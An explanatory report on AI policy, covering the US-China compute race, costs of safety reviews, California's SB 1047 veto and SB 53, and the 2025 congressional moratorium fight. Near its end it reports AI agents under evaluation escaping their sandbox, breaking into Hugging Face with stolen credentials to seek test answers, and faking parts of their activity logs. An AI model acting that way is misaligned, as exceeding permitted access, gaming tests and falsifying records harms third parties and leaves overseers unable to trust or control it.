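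China is stronger in data centers and electricity than in chips. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how China's expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips only if China has enough of them.

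Chinese developers stay within months of American ones despite having much less domestic hardware, partly because they rent computing power abroad. Through foreign cloud services, China has access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. Chinese companies also learn from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and training their own systems on those answers.

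### Whether a lead of months would be decisive

Sacks has said that losing the AI race would have significant repercussions, MeriTalk reports, and Trump goes further, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The best argument for this view is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose American labs build systems that double the pace of research, and Chinese labs do the same six months later. In those six months, the Americans would make as much progress as they previously made in a year, so their lead in ability would double. They might be able to use that lead to break into an adversary's military networks, or to secure their own, before China caught up.

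If progress is steadier, a lead of a few months matters less, because China would gain each new ability soon after the United States. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still became a superpower. How widely companies and armies use AI may also matter more than which country has the best model in a given month.

Nobody knows which of these accounts is right. But if AI research accelerates sharply, safety failures become more dangerous, because developers have less time to notice that a system is misbehaving. So anyone who thinks the lead is decisive also has a strong reason to want American models to be secure and controllable.

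### What a delay would cost

If a rule delayed one American model by four weeks, the delay would use up 10% to 15% of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks estimated. That is a real loss, though most of the lead would remain.

A four-week review is realistic. In Fox's *David Sacks warns overregulation could cost US the AI race to China*, Sacks explains a 30-day review period for advanced models, aimed particularly at cyber risks, while discussing the administration's approach. Companies sometimes choose to wait much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work. If a required review overlaps with testing that a company would do anyway, the extra delay could be much shorter than the review.

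The publishing and reporting duties in state frontier AI laws need not delay a release. Staff can write a safety framework while engineers train the model, and a developer reports an incident after it happens.

Delays add up if they hold back work on the next model. The table assumes that an American developer makes two major models a year and that Chinese progress continues unchanged.

| Rule | Time lost after one year | Time lost after three years | Share of a six-month lead |
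|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and report incidents | None | None | 0% |
| Four-week review before each public release, while other work continues | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 15% |
| Requirements that slow all research by 5% | 2.6 weeks | 7.8 weeks | 30% |
| Four-week halt after each model before work on the next can start | 8 weeks | 24 weeks | 92% |

A four-week review before public release delays every model by four weeks, but the delay does not accumulate. The developer can keep using the model internally during the review, so its research need not slow down. A rule that restricted internal use could delay development much more, because developers increasingly use each model to help build the next. Legislators who want safety testing without a growing delay therefore have a good reason to let research continue during the review, although this would not address any danger from internal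 use.

Some rules could protect the lead. If Chinese spies stole the weights of an unreleased American model (the numbers produced by training that make it work), China could run the model without training its own. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they secure such weights. The requirement doesn't guarantee security, but if it led even one company to prevent a theft, it could preserve more of the lead than the paperwork used up.

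### Whether China would slow down

China already regulates its AI companies, in some ways more strictly than any American state does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the service's answers must be acceptable. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

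These rules are largely about political control. They forbid content that undermines the socialist system, and they exempt research and services that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China. They can delay a chatbot's launch without delaying the training of the model behind it, so they don't show that Beijing would slow frontier development to prevent a catastrophe. But companies such as DeepSeek came close to the American frontier under these rules, which makes it hard to argue that any check before release would be ruinous.

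China's president, Xi Jinping, has also called for cooperation on safety. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi had made a similar appeal at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). That month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions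 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because none of these steps limits how powerful a model either country can build, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down. Speaking to the full summit on the same day, Xi (2026) called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged their broad application (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders'*). Chinese developers would probably keep going through a pause that only Americans observed, and opponents of such a pause are right to worry about that.

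### Why critics focus on chip exports

Many people who want to preserve the American lead think chip exports matter far more than safety rules. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, so three million would match the processing power of about 37 sites the size of Horinger.

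*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or about 11% every four weeks. By that rough measure, delaying American developers by four weeks would help China about as much as giving Chinese developers 11% more computing power. For three million H200s to add only 11%, China would already need the equivalent of about 27 million, which is 27 times what it rents abroad. Sales on that scale would therefore probably reduce the US lead much more than a single short review would, even though computing power isn't the only source of progress and Chinese companies would use many of the chips to serve customers rather than to train models.

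In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Supporters of chip sales, including Huang, argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of revenue that would fund its research. This argument would be stronger if Huawei could make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

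The Commerce Department tightened the controls in November 2026. Its new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power in the government's unit of chip performance, and it is equal to about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license. Officials also fear that advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will end up in China, so the rule requires licenses for those shipments, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

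Chip policy could still change. Huang, who had considerable influence on the White House's approach to China, resigned from Nvidia in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, as Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The scandal has emboldened members of Congress who want stricter export controls, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The November rule already imposes costs on American chipmakers and cloud companies for national security. An administration that accepts those costs can't easily object to safety rules just because they burden the industry, though it can argue that export controls do more for the American lead.

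### The case against any avoidable delay

A person could accept all of this and still oppose safety reviews. The government can both restrict chip exports and avoid delaying American models, so the harm from chip sales doesn't justify the smaller harm from delaying them. The lead may also be shorter than it looks. If it is three months, the low end of Sacks's 2025 estimate, a four-week delay is 31% of it. And if the first country to automate AI research gains a lasting advantage, arriving a week late could be almost as bad as arriving a year late.

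Reviews also tend to grow. Moriarty reports that Sacks argued that every month counts and warned against an FDA for AI, referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months, which is longer than Sacks's estimate of the entire U.S. lead. A four-week AI review could gradually become a similar process as officials add tests after each accident and face more blame for approving a dangerous model than for holding back a useful one.

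This is a strong argument against licensing and a reason to put firm deadlines in any law that requires testing, but it is not an argument against a duty to publish and report. Accidents can also cause delays, which may last much longer than a review. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months.

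## California: one safety bill vetoed, another signed

California's legislature has passed two bills on the safety of frontier AI, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their own safety rules, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

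### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to guard against "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. Critical harms also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

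Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft by sophisticated attackers, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted version of that protocol. The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The bill's limit to copies under the developer's control weakens this objection.

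The vetoed bill would have required developers to test whether a covered model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Developers could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk remained. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

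The attorney general could sue a developer for damages. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its safety protocol with those of rivals with similarly powerful models.

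### The campaign against SB 1047

Opponents relied heavily on the economic argument. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, which would burden startups. Jennifer Barrera, who heads the California Chamber of Commerce, said in a statement after the veto that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub at "tremendous risk".

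Wiener also faced opposition from his own party. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom about the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). Some technology executives called the concerns "science fiction".

SB 1047 would not have applied directly to most startups, because very few could spend $100 million training one model. The more serious worry was that startups would lose access to the open models many of them build on, which larger companies release for free. The bill would have made those companies take reasonable care over some modified copies as well as the original, and a company might have stopped releasing its best models rather than be responsible for what strangers did with them. Nobody could say how likely this was, but it was a better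 argument than the claim that developers would leave the state, because a developer that moved to Texas would probably still have had to comply if it wanted to offer its models to Californians.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported it, as did Elon Musk, whose AI company it might have covered.

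Anthropic came to view SB 1047 more favorably as legislators amended it. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to penalize developers after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent, rather than dictate safety practices in advance. In August legislators limited the largest fines to roughly those cases, dropped a proposed new regulatory agency, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

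The legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, despite the economic arguments against it. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill covered the wrong models. By regulating only the largest and most expensive ones, it could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether they were used in a high-risk setting. He gave the economy less weight, but noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned that the bill might curtail innovation.

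Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous. In 2022 researchers altered a drug-design system to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. That system was far too small for SB 1047 to cover. Extending the bill to such systems would have closed the gap he described, but it would also have strengthened the economic objection, because the bill would have applied to many more companies and university laboratories.

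Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. But he wanted any law to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing, and he noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was already working on guidance about national security risks.

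### The expert working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers choose their own safety practices but have to disclose them, and outsiders can check what they disclose.

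The group argued for disclosure on the grounds that developers know far more about the risks of their models than anyone else does. It compared them with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. It recommended that developers report serious incidents to the government and that users be able to report them voluntarily. It also suggested protecting employees who report dangerous but legal conduct, since a company can ignore its own safety policy without breaking the law.

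The group warned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate. DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small developer could build an influential and potentially risky model. A revenue threshold could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments based on the report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The amendments turned SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies.

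### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties don't apply to them.

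A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't set a standard for any of them, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. As a result, a company that promises little takes on less legal risk than one that promises a lot. A company can weaken its framework later, but it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

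With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed and what it found. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices.

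Developers have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If they discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
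- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such deception

The law forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly covers illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow protection to late amendments.

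The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### What legislators dropped

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No threshold | Most duties start above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Had to show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developer chooses the content |
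| Shutdown ability | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees who work on these risks |
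| Updating the thresholds | A state agency could do it by regulation | A state department advises the legislature |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| State lawsuits for damages | Allowed | Dropped |

Legislators weakened SB 53 during 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes they made to address opponents' concerns. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030, applied to companies with revenue above $100 million, protected contractors who reported dangers, and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

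### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The legislature supported the two bills about equally. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. Legislative support therefore doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it concentrates even more on the biggest companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out before the final vote and quoted the working group's warning about company size.

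The lighter duties are the best explanation. Wiener said he had worked with Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The new bill dropped the parts of SB 1047 that could have delayed a release or led to a large court judgment. Its remaining requirements were close to what leading companies already did voluntarily, so it was hard to argue that they would wreck the industry. Trade groups still objected that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive and that developers might not have all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The law addresses the second objection by letting developers amend their reports later.

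The expert report probably helped too. Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and he could now say that his own experts had recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The report helps explain why the bill was about transparency, but not why it was so mild, since legislators followed only some of its advice. The report had emphasized independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits. They also raised the revenue threshold fivefold, despite the report's advice against thresholds based on company size.

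Support from companies mattered less, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 even though Anthropic cautiously favored it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without its earlier reservations, arguing that competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure if there were no such law. Its endorsement undercut the claim that the whole industry saw regulation as a threat, but other leading companies and investors argued that state rules could hurt American competitiveness, according to The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law*.

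When Newsom signed SB 53, he mentioned the lack of a federal framework. Congress hadn't passed one in 2024 either, but Biden's reporting requirements were in force then. By September 2025 Trump had revoked them, so a governor who wanted any binding rules on frontier developers had more reason to sign a state law. Under SB 53, the state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

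### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published a framework for complying with it the month before. OpenAI, which predicted in 2024 that regulation would drive talent out of California, still has its headquarters in San Francisco, as does Anthropic. This counts against the idea that any frontier safety law would make the industry leave the state. It is weaker evidence about the effects of SB 1047, which would have required much more of developers.

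The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, apparently to look for the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

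State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was killed or injured, and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind of incident is deception. KQED reports that the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The incident was therefore arguably reportable, though the state would also have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

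Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and the text of the bill mostly supports him. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, or if important controls failed, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the hack demonstrably increased that risk. It's much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Its pre-release duties would not have applied to models that a developer was only training or evaluating, although its cybersecurity rules would have. An annual audit might or might not have found the flaw in OpenAI's closed environment. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

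It's hard to tell how well developers are complying with the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, identified the problem before the law took effect. Without audits, the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn that a company has broken its own framework. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

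Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program by February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and on 29 September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November. He accused OpenAI of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A suit over the hack doesn't need to rely on SB 53, because the law leaves developers' duties under other state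 laws in place.

California returned to audits in 2026, adopting laws that set standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. Newsom's office described them as the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Cuéllar, one of the writers, helped lead Newsom's working group and now works at Anthropic. The state's first summary of incidents reported by developers is due in January 2027.

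## The 2025 attempt in Congress to freeze state AI laws

In May 2025, while California's legislators were still working on SB 53, the U.S. House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws like it for ten years. The One Big Beautiful Bill, as Trump called it, ran to more than a thousand pages and contained most of his tax and spending plans. The moratorium on state AI laws took up about two pages.

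The bill passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, the privacy association IAPP reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said in June that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it. A no vote from her would have been enough to defeat the bill.

### What the House passed

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives approved would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The ban would have covered laws already in force, though legislatures could still have passed new ones. The text defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and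 materially influences a human decision. That definition could easily have included a formula that an insurer uses to set premiums.

The exceptions were narrow. States could still enforce provisions that carried a criminal penalty, an exemption that House members added shortly before the vote. They could also enforce a law that met three conditions at once:

- its main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption
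- it put no substantive requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable software the same way
- any fee it charged was reasonable and based on costs

A state's ordinary consumer protection law treats AI like any other product, but it would have failed the first condition because its purpose isn't to speed up AI adoption. A state could have replied that such a law doesn't regulate AI. That argument might well have worked in court, but a company facing a lawsuit could still have disputed it.

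The House bill would clearly have made SB 53 unenforceable, because SB 53 applies only to AI, makes developers publish documents, and carries civil penalties. The bill was a form of ceiling preemption, in which federal law limits how strict state rules can be, but it allowed no state laws of this kind and put no federal safety rule in their place.

### Why the ban became a condition on broadband money

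An ordinary bill would have needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, while a reconciliation bill needed none. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions out of reconciliation bills if they don't directly concern the budget. Any senator can object, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

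Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the flat ban on enforcing state AI laws as a condition on federal funding because the ban alone didn't change federal spending or taxes (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

Cruz chose BEAD. Congress created the program in late 2021 to fund broadband in 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The program already had $42.45 billion. Cruz's text, released on 5 June, added $500 million for AI infrastructure and required states to pause their AI rules to be eligible, Roll Call (2025) reported. The parliamentarian accepted a version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025).

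Congress often attaches conditions to grants. In the 1980s it withheld some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition in 1987. But in 2012 the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funding to make them expand the program. So it mattered legally as well as politically whether Cruz's condition covered only the new $500 million or all of BEAD.

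Cruz's committee insisted that the conditions applied only to the new money. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, the committee said a state that didn't want any of that money could ignore them, and called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states".

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. The federal government had already committed the $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the bill would freeze this second step until a state certified that it had paused its AI laws. Federal officials could also take the money back and reissue it with the new condition. She cited Utah, which makes businesses tell customers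 when they are dealing with generative AI. By her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law or risk $317 million, even if it never asked for the new money.

Utah had about 0.75% of BEAD's funds. The same share of the new money would have been less than $4 million.

Both readings were a problem for the moratorium's supporters. If Cruz was right, California could turn down a fairly small grant and keep its AI laws, so the patchwork of state laws would have survived in the states that regulated most. Nearly every state would have had to comply under Cantwell's reading, but only because Congress was threatening to cut off broadband projects, many of them in rural areas that vote Republican.

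### The case for a pause

Cruz's summary of his proposal described state regulation as "strangling AI deployment" and compared it to the European Union's precautions, according to FOX 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes withholding broadband funding from states that regulate AI*. His main examples were California and Colorado. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that California's legislature had passed a bill that would have had a "crippling effect on American AI", and that Colorado's law "turns AI into the left's DEI police". Newsom had vetoed the California bill, SB 1047, and the Colorado law hadn't taken effect yet, so no company had paid penalties under either. Cruz could fairly answer that he wanted to stop such laws before they did any damage, but that meant he was relying on predictions.

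Business groups mostly argued that differing state laws would hurt small companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that small businesses lacked the resources to handle conflicting rules, and the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called the cost of complying "a complete barrier to entry". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects these and other statements from manufacturers, retailers and conservative groups. Several also made the argument about China. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, said the United States was winning the global AI race but could not take its lead for granted.

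According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the pause was also a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and had the support of Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser. Sam Altman had told Cruz's committee in May that it was "no accident" that so much innovation happened in America, which Kiowa County Press took as praise for the country's light regulation.

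Retailers had one of the better versions of the argument. A chain with shops in thirty states might use the same software everywhere to screen job applicants, and checking it against thirty sets of rules costs money. The National Retail Federation acknowledged that there was much to learn from states already regulating AI, but wanted a pause so that Congress could set national standards. However, the House bill set no deadline for those standards, and companies would have had much less reason to ask for a federal law once the states could no longer act.

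### Republican objections

Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders on 27 June to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the group, and Utah's governor also signed, as Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported. The governors supported the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American AI dominance, but could not accept a provision that "takes away states’ powers to protect our citizens", according to Hub City Radio's *Governor Rhoden and colleagues urge Congress to remove AI provision*.

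The governors could oppose the moratorium without disputing that AI was good for growth. Many Republican states had passed AI laws, and the moratorium applied equally to those laws and California's. Some Republican senators objected for this reason and because the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). So tying the moratorium to BEAD got it past the parliamentarian but also reduced support for it.

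Attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban. They enforce most of these laws, so they had reason to object. State legislators, labor unions, religious organizations and more than 100 consumer and children's advocacy groups joined them, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Republicans found it especially hard to dismiss child-safety groups as enemies of business.

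### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had worked for years on bills to protect children online and to stop people from using AI to copy musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to spare some state laws on these subjects, provided those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (Insurance Journal, 2025).

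A draft on Blackburn's website, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, matches those terms. It fixed two problems. A general law no longer had to promote AI to remain enforceable, and the pause would bind only states that accepted some of the new $500 million. But if a state accepted new funds and then enforced its AI laws, federal officials could still take back grant money, and the draft didn't clearly limit this to the new funds. It also left out the House's exemption for laws with criminal penalties.

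The exemption for children's safety laws covered only "generally applicable" laws, so a law written specifically for AI companions that talk to children might not have qualified. Even a general law could have ended up in court over whether it imposed an undue burden. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects statements from advocacy groups, which warned that technology companies would use this vague standard to challenge nearly any state law. A road safety group also feared for state rules on self-driving cars.

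Blackburn abandoned the deal within 24 hours. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. IAPP reported that in a Senate floor speech, she listed AI and privacy bills that Congress had failed to pass and added, "you know who has passed it? It is our states."

She and Cantwell then proposed an amendment to delete the whole section, including the $500 million. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the section, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Cruz voted to delete his own provision. He said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and blamed "outside interests" for its collapse.

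### How to read the 99 to 1 vote

Opposition to federal preemption was narrower than this result suggests. The amendment needed only a simple majority, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported it, four Republicans were enough to pass it. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". After Blackburn withdrew, Republicans who favored preemption had little to gain from publicly supporting a provision that would probably fail and that their own governors might oppose.

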